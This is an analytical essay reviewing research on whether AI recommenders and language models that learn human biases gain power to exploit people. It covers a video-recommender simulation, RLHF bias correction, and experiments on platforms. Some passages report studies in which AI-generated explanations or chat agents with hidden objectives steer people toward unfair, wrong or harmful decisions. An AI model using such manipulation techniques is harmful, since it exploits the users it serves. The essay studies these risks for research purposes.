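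The same assumption about features gives a rough comparison of the systems on the first day. The system that knows preferences starts near zero, the ignorant one at about −14, and the one that knows only irrationalities at about −20. In this model, a recommender that knows everything about a user harms her much less than one that knows only her irrationalities, which supports Gorman and Armstrong's view that the latter is the worst case. The omniscient recommender also does much less harm than the ignorant one, which keeps offering videos that don't suit her and that she sometimes finishes anyway.

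### How much depends on the assumptions

The simulation cannot show that knowing irrationalities gives a system more power than knowing preferences, because both have the same role in the formula for finishing a video. Gorman and Armstrong acknowledge that this symmetry is why the two systems perform equally. They also warn that learning too much about irrationalities increases an algorithm's effective power. This is true in the model, but learning about preferences increases it just as much.

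The difference in harm comes from the reward formula, which depends only on preferences. A system that has access to preferences will match them better than one that doesn't, so the ranking of the two partly informed systems was predictable. The ranking also doesn't depend on how valuable the user's other activities are, because raising the constant in 10 − 100Δ_R² adds the same amount to the reward for every finished video, and the user finishes equally many videos with either system.

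But that constant does affect whether the omniscient system harms users at all. Its videos miss a user's taste by about 0.16 on a typical feature, and a miss of 0.14 would leave her neither better nor worse off. If the constant were above about 13 instead of 10, meaning that she had slightly less valuable things to do, the system would benefit her. Letting it choose from three or four thousand videos a day instead of 1,000 would have roughly the same effect, because it could find better matches.

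If the constant were above about 27, the omniscient system would be better for her than the aligned one. This is possible because the aligned system ignores the chance that she will stop watching, and she stops more than half the time. A recommender that maximised her reward would weight her enjoyment of each video by her chance of finishing it.

Irrationalities in the model also work much like tastes. A highly susceptible user is put off by a video with too few tricks, just as a lover of complicated plots is put off by a simple one. In reality, a video with more tricks may simply be more effective. According to Gorman and Armstrong, the worst case is one where irrationalities are very easy to exploit and preferences are hard to infer from behaviour, which the symmetrical model leaves out. The model also assumes that exploitation is harmless in itself, so users lose only by watching videos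 they don't much enjoy. Gorman and Armstrong point out that real exploitation could do further damage, such as by distorting people's preferences, and that people who suspected it might try to avoid it.

### Who decides what counts as a trick

The modellers decided which five features were preferences. If they swapped the labels, every recommender that maximises watching would make the same choices, but the user's rewards would change. Finishing video B would be worth +5 to her, and finishing video A −50. Armstrong and Mindermann's result applies here too, since nobody could tell from a record of what she watched which labels were right. The reward formula is the normative assumption that determines which features count as preferences.

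Gorman and Armstrong list cliff-hangers among the irrationalities, but Li and Tuzhilin (2026), in *When Does a Recommendation Spark Curiosity?*, treat something similar as a service to viewers. Their recommender estimates how far each video opens a gap between what a person knows and what she wants to know. In a month-long experiment in 2021 with 516,201 users of a large Asian video platform, it raised the share of recommendations that led to a completed view by 1.97 percentage points, and the platform still uses it. Someone who stays up late to find out how a story ends might enjoy it or might wish she had gone to bed, and the experiment doesn't distinguish between the two because it measured only clicks, completed views and time spent.

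Engineers at YouTube had to make a similar decision for its short-video service. Chang, Montazer and colleagues (2026) explain in *Mend the Measurement Gap* that a person may watch a video for a long time because she enjoys it or because she is watching passively. Their system separates estimated preference from the effects of the video's length, the user's general habits and the viewing session. The engineers chose in advance which influences to treat as distortions, and used signals such as survey answers and negative feedback to tell good engagement from bad. In a 14-day test, the system raised YouTube's main measure of viewer enjoyment by 2.67%. Choosing the distortions by hand can evidently be useful, although a preference for long videos would be hard to distinguish from the length effect that the system removes.

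### Grounded knowledge and sudden jumps

A recommender may also hold information that it can't yet interpret. Gorman and Armstrong say that an algorithm has grounded knowledge when it has data and a way of connecting the data to what they describe in the world. Their example of an algorithm without grounded knowledge is Google Flu Trends, which estimated the spread of influenza from web searches. If someone searched to find out whether to worry that his nose was still dripping after a fight, the service might have counted the search as evidence of flu.

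The simulated recommenders have a similar limitation. They receive a timeline of each feature's strength throughout a video and the time at which the user stopped watching, but they use only each feature's average and whether she reached the end. A person with the same records might guess that she stopped at the moment that suited her least, and work out from this what she dislikes or which tricks fail on her.

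Gorman and Armstrong simulated a grounded system by letting the ignorant one learn one of the user's ten numbers whenever she rejects a video. The number is chosen at random and may be one the system already has. The grounded system starts no better than the ignorant one, soon overtakes both partly informed ones, and approaches the omniscient one. On average, it needs six or seven rejections to learn five different numbers, as many as the partly informed systems start with, and about 29 to learn all ten. Because the simulation supplies correct numbers, it shows how valuable grounding would be, but not whether an algorithm could achieve it from timelines.

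Gorman and Armstrong worry more that a system could collect such records for years without being able to interpret them, and then suddenly gain that ability. They call the unused store of records an overhang. An analyst can do little with a spreadsheet that has a million rows and no column headings, but ten words of headings could make all of it useful at once. A system's power could similarly jump without any new data about people, so earlier tests might give little warning.

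Gorman and Armstrong did not simulate a recommender's jump from ignorance to omniscience. In their model, the jump could raise the share of videos finished from about 40% to 77% at most, which they accept would be fairly trivial. They expect much greater effects from the systems that run search results, news feeds and social media. However, the model gives no particular reason to fear the jump for users' sake. The system would learn users' preferences along with their weaknesses, and their reward would rise from roughly −14 to −2.4. The danger has to come from what a more capable system could do beyond choosing videos, which the model doesn't cover.

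### Engagement and stated preferences on real platforms

Gorman and Armstrong cite a field experiment with real users of MovieLens, a film recommendation website. In *Explicit or Implicit Feedback?*, Zhao, Harper and colleagues (2018) randomly assigned 1,508 users to six recommenders and followed each user for a month. One recommender predicted how users would rate films. Another predicted positive actions, such as clicking for details or adding a film to a wishlist.

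The action-based recommender produced more engagement on most measures, though users did not visit the site significantly more often. Users responded positively to a recommendation on 14.7% of their visits to the front page, compared with 7.4% for the ratings-based one. But negative responses also rose, from 2.0% to 5.2%, and users looked through about 73 pages of further recommendations instead of 42. A third recommender that combined both predictions kept most of the positive responses without significantly increasing this browsing.

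Gorman and Armstrong present the experiment as a demonstration of how exploiting people's irrationalities harms them. They describe "negative engagement" as clicks by people who were struggling to find what they wanted. Zhao and colleagues used the term more broadly, to include low ratings and clicks on "not interested" as well as extra browsing. Someone who marks a film as uninteresting is correcting the recommender, and it is hard to see how this exploits her. Users who browsed more tended to be less satisfied, but overall satisfaction did not differ significantly between the two recommenders, and was slightly higher for the action-based one. With only about 60 survey answers per recommender, the experiment could have missed a modest difference. It shows that optimising for clicks can waste people's effort, but it does not show that doing so exploits their biases.

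Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, tested the gap between engagement and stated preferences more directly. In February 2023, for each of 806 Twitter users, they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based algorithm would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. They mixed the two sets and asked users, for each tweet, whether they wanted to see others like it.

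Users liked the algorithm's choices slightly better overall (by 0.06 standard deviations), but liked its choices of political tweets less (by 0.18). The tweets it chose also expressed more anger (by 0.47) and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents or allies (by 0.24). Yet Twitter's own experiments had found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the site.

The small overall gain is what we would expect from the simulation. An engagement-maximising recommender that has some information about people's tastes should do better than an unranked feed, even if it does worse than an aligned recommender. The result for political tweets is harder to reproduce in the simulation. It generates preference features and tricks independently, so a recommender that selects for tricks has no tendency to find content people dislike. But on political Twitter, the posts that get a reaction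 may often be the ones people would rather not see.

When Milli and colleagues re-ranked the tweets by users' survey answers, the resulting feed was less angry and less partisan. But this was mostly because it had fewer tweets from the other political side and less hostility towards the user's own side. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. The answers may therefore be biased too, or may express a real preference for the company of allies, and we can't tell which from the survey. The re-ranking also used only about 20 tweets per user, half of them chosen for engagement, and the participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general.

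A platform can sometimes satisfy its users more without giving up engagement. In *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) trained a recommender at Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, partly on users' answers to the question "Are you satisfied with this video?" In a seven-day test in two parts of the service, watch time rose by about 0.5%, and the measure of satisfied answers rose by 0.9% in one part and 0.5% in the other. These gains are small, and answers are scarce because the company asks the question for only about one view in 200 and users answer fewer than 2% of those requests.

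In the simulation, a system that knows only users' irrationalities gets more videos finished and does less harm as it learns their preferences. These two goals conflict when a system that already knows preferences then learns which tricks work. Kuaishou's existing recommender, trained mainly on clicks and watch time, was probably closer to the first case.

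## Whether values can be learned without learning biases

Much of the research on inferring values from flawed behaviour takes the opposite approach to the one Gorman and Armstrong recommend. It models how a person goes wrong so that an algorithm can correct for her mistakes and recover what she wanted. Owain Evans and colleagues (2016) wrote known biases into such a model by hand. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019), Rohin Shah and colleagues had an algorithm learn the biases from data instead. Lawrence Chan and colleagues (2021) found that modelling a person's irrationality can give better estimates of her reward function than assuming she is perfectly rational.

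Tan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, see problems both with giving an algorithm a list of biases and with having it learn them itself. A list contains only the biases psychologists have discovered so far, and leaving out an important one leads to wrong inferences. An algorithm that learns biases itself needs some constraint on the kinds of mistake it considers, because Armstrong and Mindermann's theorems show that it could otherwise conclude almost anything.

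The woman at the canteen shows how an incomplete list of biases can mislead. She prefers salad, but orders cake 90% of the time when the screen lists it first and 20% of the time when it doesn't. Suppose each dish is listed first half the time. She then chooses cake on 55% of days, and an algorithm that ignores the listing order infers that she values it about 0.2 units more than salad. A second algorithm accounts for people's bias towards whatever comes first by assuming that it adds the same bonus to either dish. It infers that she values cake about 0.4 units more. Correcting for one bias has made the estimate worse, because the algorithm still treats her habit of eating cake as a preference for it.

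As a remedy, Tan and colleagues propose assuming that people make rational use of limited time and attention. Habits, for example, save the effort of planning. This assumption can predict biases that nobody has listed yet, and it gives more weight to decisions that people make after longer thought. It is a normative assumption, since it takes for granted that people try to get what they value, and it would rule out the perverse reading of the woman's lunch. But it doesn't address Gorman and Armstrong's worry, because a system with a general theory of when people save effort probably knows more about their irrationalities than one with a list of biases.

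### Giving less weight to biased judgements

Developers already train language models on human judgements that may be biased. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict which answer they prefer, and further training pushes the language model towards answers that the reward model scores highly. The reward model usually assumes that people prefer answer A to answer B with probability

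logistic(β × (r(A) − r(B))),

where r is the score of an answer and logistic(x) is 1/(1 + e^(−x)). The rationality parameter, β, says how reliably people pick the better answer. Developers normally give it one fixed value, which treats every comparison as equally trustworthy.

Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, set β separately for each comparison. One of their examples is the Linda problem, a classic experiment in which people read about a politically active philosophy graduate. Most then say that she is more likely to be a bank teller and a feminist than to be a bank teller, which is impossible. In the new method, a second language model acts as a judge and estimates the probability, D, that the person's preferred answer reflects a bias of this kind. The method then sets

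β = logistic(k × (θ − D)),

where θ is a threshold and k controls how sharply β falls around it. In their larger experiment θ was 0.4 and k was 30. With these settings, β is about 0.998 when D is 0.2, exactly 0.5 when D is 0.4, and about 0.002 when D is 0.6. The method therefore comes close to discarding the comparisons that look biased and learning from the rest. Unlike Evans and colleagues' approach, it doesn't work backwards from a mistake to the value behind it, so it needs some people to answer without bias.

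The judge assesses the chosen answer as well as the question, because a correct answer to the Linda problem is especially useful evidence. The benefit disappeared when Horter and colleagues let β depend only on whether the question invited bias.

They used two sets of questions designed to reveal biases. BRU has 205 questions covering 8 biases, and CogBias has about 29,000 covering 29. For each question they paired an unbiased answer with a biased one, and simulated annotators who preferred the biased answer in a chosen proportion of comparisons. The table shows how often the trained models gave the unbiased answer on CogBias. Before this training, the same model gave the unbiased answer 42.4% of the time.

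| Biased to unbiased comparisons | β fixed at 1 | β set by the judge |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 to 1 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 to 1 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

Training with a fixed β increased the majority for the biased answer from three quarters to nearly 100%. Other fixed values of β did no better. On BRU, the adjusted model gave the unbiased answer 49.2% of the time, compared with 9 to 10% for models with fixed values. However, the test had only 21 questions, and the improvement over the untrained model was not statistically significant.

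These results depend on how accurately the judge identifies each bias. For the 21 biases in CogBias that it identified with more than 85% accuracy, the share of unbiased answers rose by over 80 percentage points. For the four where its accuracy was close to chance, the share rose by one point at most.

The judge has to recognise biases as biases, which is the knowledge that Gorman and Armstrong consider most dangerous. It needed little extra teaching, however. The judge for CogBias was Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small general-purpose model, and Horter and colleagues expect that its training text had already covered the task. It consistently scored some biases the wrong way round, so they labelled 20 examples of each bias and reversed its scores where necessary. This is a small version of the minus-sign problem in Armstrong and Mindermann's proof, because the model could already distinguish the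 two kinds of answer but the researchers needed labels to establish which kind was the mistake.

Real annotators may be harder to correct than simulated ones. Real values are also harder to check than answers to the Linda problem, because there is no equivalent of probability theory for working out whether a person should prefer salad. Horter and colleagues acknowledge that letting a language model overrule people's explicit feedback risks paternalism, but say they do this only where long-running psychological experiments have shown that people choose less rationally.

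### Detecting a bias by making choices fail

In *From Observation to Intervention*, Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026) ask whether an observer can detect a bias that distorts everything a person experiences. In their model, the observer sees only a user's choices. The user repeatedly chooses among several options, each with a fixed chance of success that she doesn't know. She tracks how often each seems to succeed and increasingly favours the ones that look best. A biased user mistakes some failures for successes, or the reverse.

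A bias is static if it doesn't depend on what the user expects. Suppose a user recognises a success with probability u and mistakes a failure for a success with probability v. An option that succeeds at rate μ then seems to her to succeed at rate uμ + v(1 − μ). If u is 0.8 and v is 0.2, an option that succeeds 90% of the time seems to succeed 74% of the time. An unbiased user whose option really does succeed 74% of the time would have the same experiences, and so would make each choice with the same probability. Biechy and colleagues prove that an observer can't tell these two users apart, however long it watches them.

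A static bias can even reverse the order of the options. If u is 0.3 and v is 0.8, an option that succeeds 90% of the time seems to succeed only 35% of the time, while one that succeeds 20% of the time seems to succeed 70% of the time. The user will tend to settle on the worse option, and a system that treated her choices as her true preferences would help her get more of it.

This ambiguity is milder than the one Armstrong and Mindermann proved. Both users want successes, and an observer who could check the real success rates could tell which user was biased.

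Confirmation bias works differently because it depends on what the user already believes. A user with this bias overlooks failures of an option she trusts, and overlooks more as her confidence grows. In one simulation, she had lost 17 times as much as an unbiased user after 1,000 rounds. A system that can intervene can detect the bias by making a trusted option fail every time, because an unbiased user soon abandons the option while a biased one keeps choosing it. In simulations, the system could identify the biased user with 95% accuracy after 16 rounds if it also dictated her choices, or after 27 if it left her free to choose. Unbiased users suffered an average of about 16 forced failures in the first case and about 10 in the second.

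Biechy and colleagues haven't tested this on people. They consider even 16 forced failures far too disruptive for real use, and say that developers should never fabricate outcomes. Safe tests would need consent, low stakes and counter-evidence that people can verify. It remains open whether passive observation could reveal confirmation bias, and which interventions would best reveal a static one. Forced failures can't reveal a static bias if the user never mistakes a failure for a success, because she then interprets them as an unbiased user would.

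Gorman and Armstrong want a system to understand a person before it has control over what happens to her, but this way of learning requires the control first. The system also learns that she will stick with something that has stopped working, which a seller could use to decide when to stop delivering.

### How much power a model of behaviour gives

Li and Yin (2024), in *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, tested how well a crude model of people can predict their decisions. Participants judged, for example, whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year or whether a defendant would reoffend. An AI gave them a recommendation and showed how much each fact about the case had contributed to it. For each of four tasks, Li and Yin recorded 15 decisions from each of 42 to 80 people and trained a small neural network to predict them. The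 networks were right between 65% and 79% of the time.

Li and Yin then used the network to search for explanations that would push people towards a chosen decision while still supporting the AI's actual recommendation. In one experiment they tried to make people less fair, for example by steering them to predict that black defendants would reoffend and white ones would not. New participants who saw these explanations made significantly less fair decisions in three of the four tasks, though by only one of two measures in each. In another experiment they steered people towards the decision most likely to be correct, and accuracy rose significantly in three tasks. Participants rated the altered explanations about as transparent, useful and trustworthy as ordinary ones. Li and Yin conclude that people generally didn't notice anything wrong, although similar ratings are only indirect evidence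 of this.

The network predicted decisions from what people saw, without any concept of a bias, so it captured part of their policy, π, but not their planner, p. Li and Yin could still exploit people's misreading of explanations without finding out why they misread them. The experiment therefore supports Gorman and Armstrong's premise that knowing π gives power over people, but weakens their claim that a constrained AI is safer if it knows π than if it knows p.

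Labelled knowledge of biases can also be effective. *Guarding Against Malicious Biased Threats (GAMBiT) Experiments* (2025) describes a test in which people attacked a computer network where the defenders had planted triggers for named biases, including loss aversion and the sunk cost fallacy, and another round without triggers. *Guarding Against Malicious Biased Threats (GAMBiT)* (2025) reports that the triggers measurably changed the attackers' behaviour and that networks with triggers raised more intrusion alerts.

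A system may not need a model of behaviour. In *When AI Persuades*, Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026) had a language model write persuasive explanations for wrong answers in a fixed set of styles. More than 200 participants trusted the wrong answers almost as much as correct ones. The most effective explanations imitated experts, with a neutral tone and citations or statistics.

A learned model of people's decisions does seem useful for helping them. In *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning*, Shu, Guo and colleagues (2026) collected 21,263 decisions about whether a human or an AI had written a text. They trained a model to predict these decisions and used it to teach a language model to write better hints. People who read the new hints were right 63.7% of the time, 8 to 12% better than with hints from other training methods. Shu and colleagues describe the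 results of earlier work, such as Li and Yin's, as mixed, and object that it steers people towards a target without helping them understand the task. But their own training rewards any hint that makes the right answer more likely. The same training would presumably produce misleading hints just as readily if it rewarded the wrong answer.

None of these experiments compares a system that knows only p with one that knows only π. But they suggest that a designer who wants to exploit people has several ways to do it, and that withholding the names of biases would block only one.

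### Asking people, or reading psychology

Gorman and Armstrong don't describe a method for learning values directly. The obvious candidate is asking people, which reinforcement learning from human feedback already does on a large scale, but models trained this way can learn people's biases too. Horter and colleagues' models with a fixed β learned from people's answers without any information about biases, and reproduced the biases almost every time.

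The people who design the questions can know about biases even if the AI doesn't. The canteen could ask the woman in the morning what she would like for lunch, show her the dishes in both orders and give her time to think. The AI would get better answers without learning what was wrong with her choices at the counter. This may be the most literal way to follow the 2022 advice. But the designers can only guard against mistakes they know about, so the objection to lists of biases applies to them too. They also have to assume that her morning answer counts for more than her choice at noon.

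Armstrong has suggested an easier way to supply normative assumptions. If an AI already understands human concepts, it might be enough to point it to a collection of psychology research and tell it to take this as roughly true. That one instruction could supply far more assumptions than programmers could write by hand. It would also give the AI decades of experiments on anchoring, loss aversion and framing, including which effects are strongest and when they occur. The AI would then learn people's biases in order to learn their values, which Gorman and Armstrong advise against. It is also unclear whether the AI would learn the values. Psychologists often disagree about whether a pattern of choice is a mistake, and an average effect in an experiment doesn't show what a particular person wants.

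Ordinary writing is another possible source of information about human values. Tan and colleagues suggest that language models, by imitating human text, may have learned roughly what people mean by evaluative words such as "helpful" or "healthy". A model could learn more about people's reasons from text than from a record of their choices. But the same text includes advertisements, confidence tricks and psychology textbooks, from which a model could also learn about human biases.

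### What the advice can mean for language models

To keep a language model from learning about biases, developers would have to remove much more than psychology papers from its training data. Novels, adverts and arguments also show how people go wrong, and even Mistral's small model had learned enough to recognise most of the biases in CogBias. Li and Yin's network needed only 630 to 1,200 decisions per task, so a system without this knowledge might soon learn a useful part of it from its users. Withholding data about how people respond to AI systems may be more practical. Li and Yin argue for securing such data to prevent others from building behaviour models like theirs.

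The advice about order is also hard to follow literally, because language models first learn about people's values, mistakes and behaviour all at once, from huge collections of text. Developers train them to act on people's preferences only afterwards. But the order matters to Gorman and Armstrong because of a system's power, which depends on what it can do as well as what it knows. Developers can still check how well a model serves people before they let it keep records of individual users or run experiments on them.

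Restricting how a model uses its knowledge looks more promising. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 233 people to chat agents that all ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o and had information about the user's personality. In hypothetical scenarios about emotional problems, participants switched to a harmful option in 12.8% of cases after talking to an agent instructed to benefit them, and in 42.3% after talking to one with a hidden objective. When the agent with the hidden objective also had a list of established manipulation tactics, the figure was 41.5%. Changing the objective therefore made a large difference, but adding the list of tactics made almost none. We can't tell from this experiment how well an agent with no knowledge of psychology would have done.

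Horter and colleagues' judge is an example of restricted use. It scores comparisons during training and never talks to users, so it has little opportunity to exploit anyone. But the restriction applies only to that copy of the model. Anyone can download Mistral's model and give another copy a different objective.
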